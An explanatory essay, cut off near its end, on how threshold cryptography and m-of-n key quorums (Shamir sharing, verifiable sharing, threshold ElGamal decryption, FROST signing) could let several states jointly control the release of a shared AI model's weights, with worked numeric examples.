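# Threshold cryptography and m-of-n quorums for releasing jointly trained model weights

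## What would a key quorum over a jointly trained model control?

Threshold cryptography divides the use of a secret key among several holders, each of whom has a share of the key. In an m-of-n quorum, any m of the n holders can use the key by acting together, and m is called the threshold. Fewer than m holders cannot use the key, even if they pool their shares.

If several states train an AI model together and each fears that another will run or publish it alone, they could encrypt the model and hold the key jointly. How much this achieves depends on what the encrypted file contains, who has to read it, and when.

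### Weights, checkpoints and keys

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numerical parameters that are adjusted in training and hold whatever the model has learned. The program that runs the model is short by comparison. The weights are also the expensive part to produce. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a leading training run at about $0.5 billion in 2025 and, by a rough extrapolation, $6.6 billion in 2028.

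During a training run, the computers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints, so that engineers can resume after a failure. A checkpoint from the last days of the run may perform almost as well as the finished model, so a quorum has to cover the late checkpoints too.

These files are large, but their size does not prevent theft. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its own weights as "multi-terabyte" in its February 2026 risk report. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer two terabytes in 1,600 seconds, or under half an hour. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owners may not notice. Running the copy takes a modest amount of computing power by a government's standards. If an accelerator (the specialised chip on which AI models run) has 192 gigabytes of memory, eleven can hold the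 weights. In its May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic said it concentrates on weights because a thief who runs the model on outside machines escapes the company's monitoring and safeguards.

Joint ownership of such a file is fragile for the same reason. A treaty can give nine states equal title to a model, but any of them with a readable copy and a data centre can ignore the treaty. Older joint ventures had less of this problem. Members of Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, could not simply copy its satellites.

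Encryption at rest, meaning the encryption of data in storage, is the obvious countermeasure. It turns the readable checkpoint (plaintext) into a file that is meaningless without the key (ciphertext). In practice engineers use two keys. Write W for the checkpoint. A random data key k, typically 256 bits or 32 bytes long, encrypts the checkpoint, and a wrapping key w encrypts the data key:

C = Enc(k, W)  and  e = Enc(w, k).

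Storage holds the encrypted checkpoint C and e, an encrypted copy of the key k. To read the checkpoint, the holder of the key w uses it to recover k from e, then uses k to decrypt C.

The second layer makes a quorum practical. The states need to guard only w and never have to handle terabytes of data. Each checkpoint can have its own data key, so decrypting one doesn't expose the others. To change the wrapping key, the states re-encrypt only 32 bytes per checkpoint, not the large files.

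Anyone who has obtained k and kept it with a copy of C can open that checkpoint at any later time without w or anyone's permission, even if the wrapping key has since been changed. Control over w therefore covers only the first opening of each checkpoint, unless the data key stays inside equipment from which it cannot be extracted.

Encryption at rest also protects weights only in storage. Accelerators normally work on plaintext weights, both in training and in use. In a joint project, the weights are therefore readable from the start of training, on machines in some member's territory. A quorum gives little control over the model unless the training system encrypts every checkpoint as it writes it and no plaintext copy survives elsewhere.

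### Decrypting, deploying and publishing

States that speak of "releasing" a model may have any of three acts in mind, and they differ a good deal in their consequences.

Decrypting a checkpoint means recovering its data key and letting a machine read the weights. Engineers need to do this for ordinary work, such as resuming training, testing the model for dangerous abilities, or adapting it to a new task. Requiring several governments to approve each decryption would slow the project to a near halt, but exempting engineers would leave much of the access to the weights outside the quorum's control.

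Deploying a model means running it for users, who send requests and receive answers while the weights stay in the data centre. The operator can restrict the service, keep records of it and switch it off, so a bad decision to deploy is at least partly reversible.

Publishing the weights lets anyone download them, and no one can recall them afterwards. The key shares then serve no purpose for that checkpoint, because the plaintext is public.

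It would make sense for states to set a higher threshold for publishing the weights than for deploying them, but a key cannot enforce the difference by itself. Both begin with the same decryption, and what happens next depends on the machine that performs it and the people who run that machine. If six states approve a deployment and the operator receives the decrypted weights, the operator can also publish them. The states can attach conditions in a release order, a signed statement of which checkpoint may run, where, with what software and until when. The order is binding only if the hardware checks it and keeps the weights from leaving. Without such hardware, states that vote to deploy must trust the operator to follow the conditions.

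### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the most explicit proposal for a quorum of this kind in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought. He proposes that a group of democracies together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries could join later.

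MacAskill takes the voting system from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. When Intelsat was founded, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the AGI project, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. His draft treaty lists deploying a model and releasing its weights as separate major decisions, which fits the distinction drawn above.

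The proposal is unusual in not leaving these decisions to the voting rules. Under Forethought's text, the weights would be encrypted, with each founding member holding parts, and could be decrypted only if two thirds of the founding members (six of nine) agreed. This rule counts members equally, however many votes they have, so the United States would be one holder among nine. A footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests "Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method". Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme divides a secret into shares, and a set number of them is enough to restore it.

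MacAskill wants the quorum to guard against defection by the United States, the strongest member. His example is the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. This is plausible, since half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. He proposes kill switches for the data centres for the same reason. If the quorum worked as he intends, a government that seized the data centres would need the shares of five other founders to read the encrypted checkpoints there. It would gain much more by seizing a data centre where the model was already running.

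The proposal gives little detail on how any of this would work. It calls for encrypting the weights and distributing "parts", which could mean pieces of the file or shares of its key. Sharing the key is much more practical, because in Shamir's scheme each share is as large as the secret itself. Nine shares of a two-terabyte file would take up eighteen terabytes, while nine shares of a 32-byte key would take up a few hundred bytes. MacAskill would also have the project contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their staff would then handle the weights before any state's share was used, and he does not specify who would encrypt the checkpoints or when. The draft treaty in his appendix has no clause on encryption. Its voting rule is also looser than the one in the main text, since it requires two thirds of the votes on major decisions but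 omits the count of founding members.

He would probably accept most of these criticisms. The encryption provision applies only "if technically feasible". He calls the text closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, does not plan to pursue this line of research, and expects to be wrong about many specifics. In the notes he adds that he has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all. The quorum is best read as a sketch of what would be desirable in such a project, with the engineering still to be done.

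### What AI companies do now

AI companies already require more than one person to approve access to weights. In July 2023 Anthropic recommended that no employee have standing access to critical systems, and that anyone who needs access ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time and give a business reason. By May 2025 the company had automated such a rule for its weights. Anthropic says an employee must authenticate with a physical security key, state a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically. This makes an intruder who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still lists the control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 states more briefly that the company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and that its access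 controls include "multi-party approval" and detailed logs.

This resembles a 2-of-n quorum in how it protects against stolen passwords, but in little else. Both approvers work for the same employer, which also administers the software that enforces the rule. The companies mention no divided key in their descriptions. A company's leadership, or the government with jurisdiction over it, could order the rule changed for everyone at once. Anthropic listed fewer "exceptions and bypasses" among its aims for improvement in 2025, so the rule evidently had some.

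A second defence relies on the weights being large. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a large transfer takes long enough for someone to detect and block it. At 10 megabits per second, the two terabytes that took under half an hour above would take about eighteen days. This limit suits a company that wants to keep its weights in one place. It is less useful against whoever runs the network, which in a joint project may be a contractor or an agency of the host state.

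In February 2026 Anthropic said its protections were not meant to stop two groups: state attackers capable of novel attacks, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It wrote that defending against them required investments beyond what it had achieved. A member of a joint project belongs to both groups, because it has a state's resources and legitimate access to the machines. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but in October it reported that it had built prototypes of isolated environments and planned to run models in them in the near future.

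None of these documents describes a frontier model secured by keys that several states hold. OpenAI's security statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme for working with governments, promises that no person or entity will gain access to its models without the company's direct approval. Abecassis and colleagues, who advocate a joint project among middle-sized AI powers, wrote in November 2025 that multinational development of frontier AI had no direct precedent. They would let the founding members decide whether to license the resulting models, have a central body run them, or release them openly. A key quorum suits central operation best. Under licensing, it would still control the weights only if the licensees did not receive them, and open release would end its control.

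### Joint training without joint custody

Joint training across borders has begun on a small scale. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, runs *Project Tapestry*, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. On 1 September 2026 it announced that four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained shared models. Each site kept its data and trained on it locally, and the sites exchanged only weights, which they merged. The coalition wants an open base model that every partner can adapt into its own version, which is nearly the opposite of keeping the weights under a quorum's control. It plans a first, small base model for the end of 2026 and an effort at frontier scale from the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if money, data and computing power allow.

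Tapestry tries to keep data at each site while sharing the model's weights, but a key quorum has to prevent that sharing. Tapestry's training method puts a working copy of the model at every site. Reporting the first results, AI Alliance says that when one site lost its connection, its peers continued with the latest update they had. This robustness helps an open project, but in a project that meant to restrict its model, it would let a departing member keep the latest weights and continue training alone. The member would still have a model, though training alone would give worse results, perhaps considerably worse. With total training held constant, merging half as often made the result about a third worse.

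A shared key no longer protects the weights once nine governments have plaintext copies, so states that want a quorum must decide before training starts how to prevent this. They must either keep the weights at sites that the members supervise together or use hardware that prevents each site's operator from reading them.

### Whom the quorum has to stop

The simplest adversary is an outside thief. Someone who steals the stored files gets ciphertext, and must then either steal m shares from m governments or find the weights in plaintext somewhere. A sensible thief will look for the plaintext. Anthropic lists several routes for attacks on its own weights, including employees' devices, suppliers' software and cloud infrastructure, and most of these would remain open wherever the model trains or runs.

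Insiders have less need to steal anything, because engineers and administrators work with decrypted checkpoints as part of their job. A quorum that approves a deployment in effect approves their access too. Splitting the key does protect against one kind of insider, a single custodian who could otherwise open every checkpoint alone.

MacAskill has in mind a member acting alone. That member holds one share of the key, which is useless by itself, but it may also host the computers, employ the guards and have legal power over the contractor. The shared key is a strong barrier against a member with no computers on its soil. If the member hosts the computers, the key protects stored files strongly but a running model only weakly.

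A coalition of members is harder to classify, because the quorum exists to let coalitions act. If six of MacAskill's nine founders decide to run a model that the other three oppose, the keys work as designed, whether the six are carrying out a lawful decision or cutting out their partners. A smaller group can also do damage, because if enough members withhold their key shares, nobody can use the model that all of them paid for.

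## How does secret sharing divide a key among states?

Suppose that nine states want any six of them to be able to recover a 32-byte wrapping key. If every state keeps a copy, a single theft exposes the key. *On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) describes a scheme in which eight states keep random numbers and the ninth keeps the sum of those numbers and the key. Any eight states together can learn nothing about the key, but if any state loses its number, nobody can recover the key.

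Ordinary locks can produce a quorum between these extremes, but it takes a lot of them. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which replaces the locks with a polynomial, begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. By the same count, nine states with a threshold of six would need 126 locks, and each state would hold 56 keys.

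### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. In general, m points with different x-values determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most m − 1. Shamir makes the secret the value of such a polynomial at x = 0 and gives each holder a different point on the curve:

1. The dealer, meaning whoever sets up the scheme, chooses a prime number p that is larger than both the secret s and the number of holders n. All arithmetic from here on is modulo p, so only the remainder after division by p counts.
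2. The dealer draws m − 1 random numbers between 0 and p − 1 and uses them as the coefficients of f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹.
3. State number i privately receives the share f(i). The prime and the states' numbers can be public.
4. To recover the secret, any m states combine their shares by Lagrange interpolation, a standard formula for finding a polynomial from its points. Since they need only f(0), it reduces to a sum: each state's share is multiplied by λᵢ, and the results add up to s. The multiplier λᵢ is the product of j / (j − i) over the other participating states j.

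The remainders modulo a prime form a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work. For example, dividing by 8 modulo 97 means multiplying by 85, because 8 × 85 = 680, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

### A 3-of-5 example

Suppose p = 97, the secret is 42, and any three of five states should be able to recover it. The dealer draws 15 and 7 as the random coefficients, so f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x².

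| State | f(x) before reduction | Share (modulo 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 53 |
| 4 | 214 | 20 |
| 5 | 292 | 1 |

Now states 1, 3 and 5 want the secret. Their multipliers are

λ₁ = (3/2)(5/4) = 15/8, λ₃ = (1/−2)(5/2) = −5/4, λ₅ = (1/−4)(3/−2) = 3/8.

Modulo 97, these multipliers are 14, 23 and 61. The sum is 14 × 64 + 23 × 53 + 61 × 1 = 2,176, which equals 22 × 97 + 42, so the states have recovered 42. A different group of three would use different multipliers and get the same result.

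### Why m − 1 shares reveal nothing

Suppose that only states 1 and 3 cooperate. If y is the share they lack from state 5, they know that

s = 14 × 64 + 23 × 53 + 61y = 78 + 61y (modulo 97).

The secret s is 42 if y is 1, 6 if y is 2, and 67 if y is 3. Each of the 97 possible values of y gives a different one of the 97 possible values of s, so the two states cannot rule out any value of s.

The general proof works the same way. Any m − 1 shares and a candidate s′ for the secret together give m points, so exactly one polynomial of degree at most m − 1 passes through them. The dealer drew the coefficients uniformly at random, so the polynomials for different candidates were equally likely. The shares therefore fit every candidate equally well, and a smaller group can't do better because it knows less.

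This is a stronger guarantee than encryption usually gives. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key to an encrypted file and recognise the one that produces sensible text, but m − 1 shares give the same attacker no way to test a guess. The proof requires the dealer to allow zero as a coefficient, because if the polynomial had to be of exactly degree m − 1, m − 1 states could rule out one candidate key.

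A real key is much larger than 42. Software commonly shares each byte of a 32-byte key separately, using a finite field with 256 elements. Each holder's share is then also 32 bytes long, and the scheme can support up to 255 holders.

### Blakley's planes

George Blakley published a different threshold scheme in June 1979, five months before Shamir's paper appeared. For a threshold of three, the secret is a coordinate of a point in three-dimensional space, and each holder receives a plane through that point. Three suitably chosen planes meet only at that point, so three holders can recover the secret. Two planes meet in a line, so two holders can't determine the coordinate.

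Sources disagree on whether Blakley's scheme has perfect secrecy. Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, call Shamir's scheme perfect "in contrast to Blakley", while Blakley and Meadows, in *Security of Ramp Schemes*, list Blakley's constructions among those with perfect secrecy. The answer depends on the version, because each plane narrows down the secret if it consists of all the point's coordinates, but carefully chosen planes avoid this leak if the secret is only one coordinate. Shamir's shares are also smaller by a factor of m. According to TU Berlin's *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions*, products rarely use Blakley's scheme.

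### Dividing the file or dividing its key

States that agree to "distribute the weights" could mean at least three things. The example here is again the trillion-parameter, 2-terabyte model, with a six-of-nine quorum.

They could cut the encrypted file into nine pieces of about 222 gigabytes. If one state loses its piece, a ninth of the file is gone. An error-correcting code can repair this weakness: it turns the file into nine pieces of about 333 gigabytes, any six of which restore it. Such codes are efficient, but as Blakley and Meadows point out, they provide virtually no cryptographic security. A thief with a few pieces gets some of the ciphertext, which is useless without the key, but someone still has to hold that key. Cutting the file only controls who can assemble the ciphertext, and any state that once had the complete file can keep a copy. (Splitting a working model by layers, so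 that different sites run different parts of it, is another matter and comes later.)

They could instead apply Shamir's scheme to the whole file. The model then survives the loss of three shares, and five stolen shares reveal nothing, even to a thief who can break every cipher in use. However, the nine shares take up 18 terabytes. Karnin and colleagues proved that no scheme with perfect secrecy can use shares smaller than the secret. If m − 1 shares leave the secret completely uncertain and one more determines it, that last share must carry as much information as the secret. The dealer would also need about 10 terabytes of random numbers for every checkpoint. To open a checkpoint, six states would have to send a total of 12 terabytes to the same place, which takes two hours and forty minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

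The third option is to encrypt the file and split only the key into shares. Each state then guards 32 bytes, and six of them send a total of 192 bytes to open a checkpoint. This tolerates as many lost or stolen shares as splitting the whole file does. The encrypted file can be stored in several places, since a copy reveals nothing to someone without the key unless the cipher is broken.

| | Cut the encrypted file | Share the whole file | Share only the key |
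|---|---|---|---|
| Each state stores | 222 GB | 2 TB | 32 bytes |
| Nine states store | 2 TB | 18 TB | 288 bytes, plus copies of the 2 TB encrypted file |
| One piece lost | File incomplete, unless the states use an error-correcting code | No effect | No effect |
| Five pieces stolen | Five ninths of the ciphertext, useless without the key | Nothing revealed | Nothing revealed about the key |

Sharing only the key is the sensible choice for a project that saves many checkpoints, but it relies on the cipher, and an insider who sees the key during a release can write it down as 64 characters on a slip of paper. If the states share the whole file instead, there is no such key, and the insider would have to smuggle out 2 terabytes. In both cases, stolen shares can add up over the years, so the states should refresh their shares from time to time, which is far easier with 32 bytes than with 2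 terabytes.

### A dealer nobody has to trust

Whoever carries out the first three steps of Shamir's scheme knows the key. If that person is an engineer employed by the host state, the other eight states may hold shares of a key that the host has kept. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, observes that a dealer divides a secret because he does not fully trust the holders, so one should expect some holders not to trust him either.

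A dishonest dealer can also hand out shares that don't lie on one curve. Suppose state 5 in the example receives 2 instead of 1. States 1, 2 and 3 would still recover 42, but states 1, 3 and 5 would get 6. No state could detect the error from its own share, and the group might not find out until it tried to open a checkpoint. A host state that acted as dealer could choose the shares so that only a quorum of its allies could recover the key.

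Verifiable secret sharing prevents this by letting each holder test its share on arrival. The first versions required the dealer and holders to exchange messages, but *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987) needs messages only from the dealer. Along with the private shares, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient a, which is a number that fixes the coefficient's value without directly revealing it. In a simplified form of the scheme, the commitment is gᵃ modulo a second, larger prime, where g is a public number. Computing gᵃ from a is easy, but recovering a from gᵃ, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is beyond today's computers if the numbers are large enough.

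The test relies on the fact that multiplying powers of g adds their exponents. For the example, take 389 as the second prime and g = 16, whose powers repeat after 97 steps. The commitments to 42, 15 and 7 are 16⁴² = 25, 16¹⁵ = 278 and 16⁷ = 171. State 2 has received the share 3 and computes

16³ = 206 and 25 × 278² × 171⁴ = 206 (modulo 389).

The two sides agree, so its share lies on the curve to which the dealer committed. Had the dealer sent 4 instead, the left side would have been 184. The state has learned this without seeing any of the coefficients. (With numbers this small it could of course work them out by trial and error.)

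But the commitments weaken Shamir's guarantee. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can derive the secret from the published commitments alone. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do this, and states have to assume that their rivals will store the commitments until one exists.

Pedersen's scheme makes the opposite trade-off. The dealer uses a second random polynomial and a second public number h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. The commitment to a coefficient a is gᵃhᵇ, where b is the matching coefficient of the second polynomial. For every possible a, some b gives the same commitment, so the published numbers reveal nothing about the secret, however powerful the attacker's computer. Each share becomes a pair of numbers, twice the size of the secret, and a dealer who can compute the discrete logarithm of h can hand out inconsistent shares that pass the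 test.

Pedersen showed that if only the dealer sends messages, no scheme can both keep the secret and rule out false shares against unlimited computing power. If the published data ruled out every false share, m − 1 holders could search for a value that passes the test for another holder. That value would be a true share, so they could use it to recover the secret. For a key that has to stay secret for decades, Pedersen's version seems the better choice. To cheat, the dealer must solve the logarithm before sending out the last share, while an attacker can work on Feldman's commitments for as many years as needed.

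According to *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, most research on verifiable sharing assumes that most holders are honest, mainly because cheating holders then cannot stop an honest dealer from sharing a secret. This assumption does not suit a six-of-nine quorum, which should keep its secret even if five states collude. The paper presents a variant of Feldman's protocol for a dishonest majority and proves it secure.

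### Generating a key that nobody knows

The dealer still knows the key after the states have tested their shares. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. In Pedersen's version, each state picks a random number and shares it with all the others using his verifiable scheme, signing every share it sends. Each state tests the shares it has received and adds them up to get its share of the final key. The key itself is the sum of all the random numbers.

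If three states pick 20, 70 and 49, the key is their sum modulo 97, which is 42, though none of the states computes it. This works because adding polynomials also adds their values at every point, including zero. The key is uniformly random as long as one state picks its number at random and fewer than m of the others collude. A state can halt the procedure by sending a bad share, but the recipient then publishes the share with the sender's signature, so everyone can see who sent it.

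Nobody can encrypt with a key that nobody knows, so the states need public-key encryption, which uses a public key to encrypt and a matching private key to decrypt. They can hold the private key as shares while the training computers use the public key to wrap the data key of each new checkpoint. With the methods described here, the public key is gˢ. A quantum computer could recover s from it, so the states lose the long-term advantage of Pedersen's commitments unless they choose a different kind of public-key encryption.

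Distributed key generation protects against a dishonest dealer, but not against a dishonest operator of the training computers, because those computers still hold the weights in readable form.

### Faults in the software

The proofs also assume correct software, and the scheme is easier to get wrong than it looks. One mistake is to use ordinary integers, as simple explanations often do. State 2 in the example would then hold 100 instead of 3. Since 100 = s + 2a₁ + 4a₂, State 2 could tell that the secret is even and rule out half the candidates using only its own share.

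Another mistake is to give a holder the number 0, because f(0) is the secret. Modulo 97, the number 97 also counts as 0, so a participant who registered as number 97 would receive the secret, 42, as its share. In 2021 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed that a widely used open-source library for threshold signatures did not check for this. A joint project would benefit from having several members write or audit the software independently, because a fault like this could let a participant bypass the quorum without breaking the mathematics.

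### False and withheld shares

When the states recover a key, they depend on one another's honesty. If states 1 and 3 submit their true shares but state 5 submits 2 instead of 1, the result is 6, which looks as plausible as any other number. State 5 knows that it added 1 to its share and that its multiplier is 61, so it subtracts 61 from 6, modulo 97, and gets the true key, 42, while states 1 and 3 are left with the wrong number.

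Karnin and colleagues proved that no threshold scheme whose shares are as small as the secret can detect such tampering from m shares alone. They suggest publishing F(s), where F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The states apply F to their result and compare the output with F(s). A mismatch shows that someone has cheated but not who. The dealer's commitments also identify the cheater, because anyone can repeat the test from the day of distribution on each submitted share. The machine should run this test before it combines any shares, because by the time a wrong result appears, the cheater may already have the right one.

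A state can gain even more by withholding its share. If six states send one another their shares in turn, the last already has the other five and can recover the key without sending its own. Desmedt and Slinko discuss an earlier model by Joseph Halpern and Vanessa Teague in which each holder wants the secret and prefers that few others have it. In that model, withholding a share is never worse for a holder than disclosing it, and sometimes better, so nobody discloses, even when all the shares would be disclosed at the same moment. Desmedt and Slinko compare this to heirs searching for buried treasure and think it describes power-sharing badly. When a group has to authorise something that benefits all of its members, or that may harm them, withholding a share can be a way of voting no.

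A joint deployment may benefit every member state, but a state that obtains the key and has a copy of the encrypted file can decrypt the model and use it without the others. The states should therefore send their shares to a machine rather than to one another.

### The machine that reassembles the key

Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques with a secret key. Three executives insert magnetic cards into a device, which makes a temporary copy of the key, signs, and later destroys the copy. Shamir writes that the device doesn't need protection against inspection because it holds no secret of its own, but this is true only between uses. While the key is in memory, whoever controls the device can copy it, and the executives cannot tell afterwards whether it was copied.

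In a joint AI project, a leaked key would do more damage than one forged cheque. If one wrapping key covers every checkpoint, a leak while the states are opening an old checkpoint for a routine test would also expose the newest. The states can limit this by creating a separate wrapping key for each checkpoint, which adds 32 bytes per state per checkpoint. The machine's operator could still keep the key to the checkpoint being opened. Threshold decryption avoids reassembling the wrapping key, because each state computes with its own share and sends only the result.

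## How can states approve a release without reassembling the key?

In threshold decryption, each state applies its share to the encrypted data key and sends the result to a machine without revealing the share. The machine can compute that data key from m such results, but it can't compute anything that would open another checkpoint.

### Threshold decryption with ElGamal

A common method builds on the public-key scheme that Taher ElGamal published in 1985. After distributed key generation, state i holds a share sᵢ of the private key s, and the public key is y = gˢ. Then:

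1. For each new checkpoint, the training computer draws a random number r and computes u = gʳ and yʳ. It turns yʳ into a wrapping key with a hash function, which condenses any input into a short value of fixed length. It encrypts the data key with this wrapping key, stores the result together with u, and erases r and yʳ.
2. To approve an opening, state i raises u to the power sᵢ and sends the result, its partial decryption, to the machine.
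3. The machine raises each partial decryption to the power λᵢ, the state's multiplier from Shamir's scheme, and multiplies the results.

The exponents add up to s, as the weighted shares do in Shamir's scheme, so the machine gets uˢ. This equals yʳ, because both are g to the power r × s. The machine can now derive the wrapping key and decrypt the data key.

In the 3-of-5 example, the private key is 42, g is 16 and the public key is 16⁴² = 25 (modulo 389). If the training computer draws r = 8, it stores u = 16⁸ = 13 and derives the wrapping key from 25⁸ = 93. States 1, 3 and 5 then open the checkpoint:

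| State | Share | Partial decryption | Multiplier λ | Partial decryption to the power λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 13⁶⁴ = 175 | 14 | 380 |
| 3 | 53 | 13⁵³ = 223 | 23 | 343 |
| 5 | 1 | 13¹ = 13 | 61 | 206 |

The product of the last column is 93, as expected, and nobody has computed 42. At realistic sizes, finding a state's share from its partial decryption would require solving the discrete logarithm problem.

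Election officials in five US states have used this method to count votes. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source toolkit that encrypts ballots under a public key generated jointly by several "guardians". A quorum of guardians decrypts only the totals, and the private key "is never explicitly reconstructed". Pedersen's original key generation kept the threshold below half of the holders so that an honest majority could always complete it. The toolkit allows higher thresholds because its designers worry more about guardians who decrypt individual votes than about guardians who refuse to decrypt the totals. States that share a model likewise worry more about unauthorized decryption than about a blocked release. The drawback is that one faulty participant can interrupt key generation, in which case the guardians stop, investigate and start again.

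In Shamir's scheme, a single machine holds the key to everything when the shares are combined. Threshold decryption avoids this, but the machine that combines the states' partial decryptions could still be rigged to keep the one data key it computes. The states should encrypt their partial decryptions so that only that machine can read them, since anyone who collects m of them can compute the data key.

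### False results and disguised requests

A wrong partial decryption gives the machine a wrong wrapping key and no hint of who caused the error. Shoup and Gennaro (2001), in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, therefore have each holder attach a proof that it used its true share. The proof, which David Chaum and Torben Pedersen devised, relies on a public value for each state, g to the power of its share. State 1's public value is 16⁶⁴ = 55. It has to show that the exponent that turns 16 into 55 also turns 13 into 175, without revealing that the exponent is 64:

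1. State 1 draws a random number, say 20, and publishes 16²⁰ = 365 and 13²⁰ = 125.
2. It hashes these numbers together with the others to get a challenge, say 3.
3. It publishes the response 20 + 3 × 64, which is 18 modulo 97.
4. Anyone can check that 16¹⁸ = 365 × 55³ (both are 85) and that 13¹⁸ = 125 × 175³ (both are 79).

The random number hides the share in the response. If the state had used a different exponent for its partial decryption, at most one of the 97 possible challenges would have let it pass, and the hash function prevents it from choosing the challenge. With the 256-bit numbers that real systems use, the chance of passing is negligible.

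Whoever requests a decryption can cheat too. Suppose the states agree to open an old checkpoint for a routine test, but the host state wants the newest one, for which u is 13. It submits 13 × 16 = 208 and claims that 208 belongs to the old checkpoint. The partial decryptions combine to 380, which the host divides by the public key, 25, to get 93. It can now open the newest checkpoint, although the other states never saw a request with the number 13.

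Shoup and Gennaro prevent this by having the encrypting computer attach another proof to every ciphertext. The proof fails if anyone alters u. Each state has to check it before computing anything, because the cheater would see the partial decryptions before anyone could check the combined result. The proof also covers a label that states can read without decrypting anything. In Shoup and Gennaro's example, key holders help the police decrypt a conversation only if the names and time on the label match a court order. A checkpoint's label could give the checkpoint's number and the hash of the encrypted file.

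The training computer writes the label when it saves the checkpoint, before anyone knows where or why the states will want to run that checkpoint. The states have to settle those terms later, in a release order.

### Signing jointly with FROST

A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key approved a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. To make a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer draws a secret one-time number t, called a nonce, and computes R = gᵗ. The signer then hashes R, the public key y and the message to get a challenge c, and computes z = t + cs, where s is the private key. The signature is the pair (R, z), and it is valid if gᶻ = R × yᶜ.

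FROST produces the same kind of signature from shares. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024; RFC 9591) specifies the protocol. The states would generate a second shared key for signing, separate from the decryption key. A coordinator, which needs no key share, relays the messages.

In **round one**, each participating state draws two secret nonces, aᵢ and bᵢ, and sends the coordinator two commitments, g^(aᵢ) and g^(bᵢ).

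**Round two.** The coordinator sends every participant the release order and the full list of commitments. A state that approves the order hashes it with the list and its own number to get a binding factor ρᵢ. It combines everyone's commitments into R, computes the challenge c as above, and returns the signature share

zᵢ = aᵢ + ρᵢbᵢ + λᵢsᵢc.

It then deletes its nonces, because using them again could expose its share of the key.

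The coordinator aggregates the signature shares by adding them. The terms λᵢsᵢ add up to s, so the total is a combined nonce plus cs, which is what a single signer would have computed.

The binding factor ties each signature share to one order and one group of signers. This guards against an attack on some earlier schemes, in which someone could open several signing sessions at once and combine the responses into a signature on a message nobody had approved.

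Threshold signing can produce an ordinary signature, which makes release orders much easier for a device to check. One version of FROST produces signatures that existing software for the widely used Ed25519 scheme accepts without modification. However, RFC 9591 (Connolly et al.) is an informational document, not an internet standard.

FROST also requires more coordination than threshold decryption. A partial decryption is a single message, so ministries can send theirs on different days. *Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such one-round protocols from interactive ones, whose participants must coordinate. In FROST, every state that took part in round one must return for round two, or the attempt fails. The coordinator can test each signature share and identify a state that sent a bad one, but the protocol cannot identify a state that stays silent. Connolly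 and colleagues suggest excluding misbehaving signers from later attempts. But among treaty partners, silence may be a lawful vote against the order, so the coordinator should just try again with a different six. With nine states, it can find six willing signers unless four or more refuse.

### A sample release order

Suppose that six of nine states approve two weeks of safety tests. Their order might read:

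| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Order | No. 14, replacing No. 11 |
| Checkpoint | Hash of the encrypted file |
| Software | Measurement (hash) of the operating system and test program |
| Site | Data centre B; public keys of 32 machines |
| Purpose | Safety tests by accredited staff; no outside users, no further training |
| Valid | 1 March 2027 to 15 March 2027, 00:00 UTC |
| Signature | Six of nine founding members |

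A device can enforce some of these terms better than others. It can compare the checkpoint's hash with the order and measure the software as it loads, and the states can verify that measurement remotely through attestation. It needs a clock that the operator can't set back to enforce the expiry date. A chip can't detect its own location, so the order names individual machines, and inspectors have to make sure that nobody moves them. The purpose is the hardest term to enforce, because the same calculations can serve a safety test or a weapons project. A device can enforce it only indirectly, through the choice of software. For example, if the test program accepts only a fixed set of questions, the staff can't use the model for much else.

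### Requiring both

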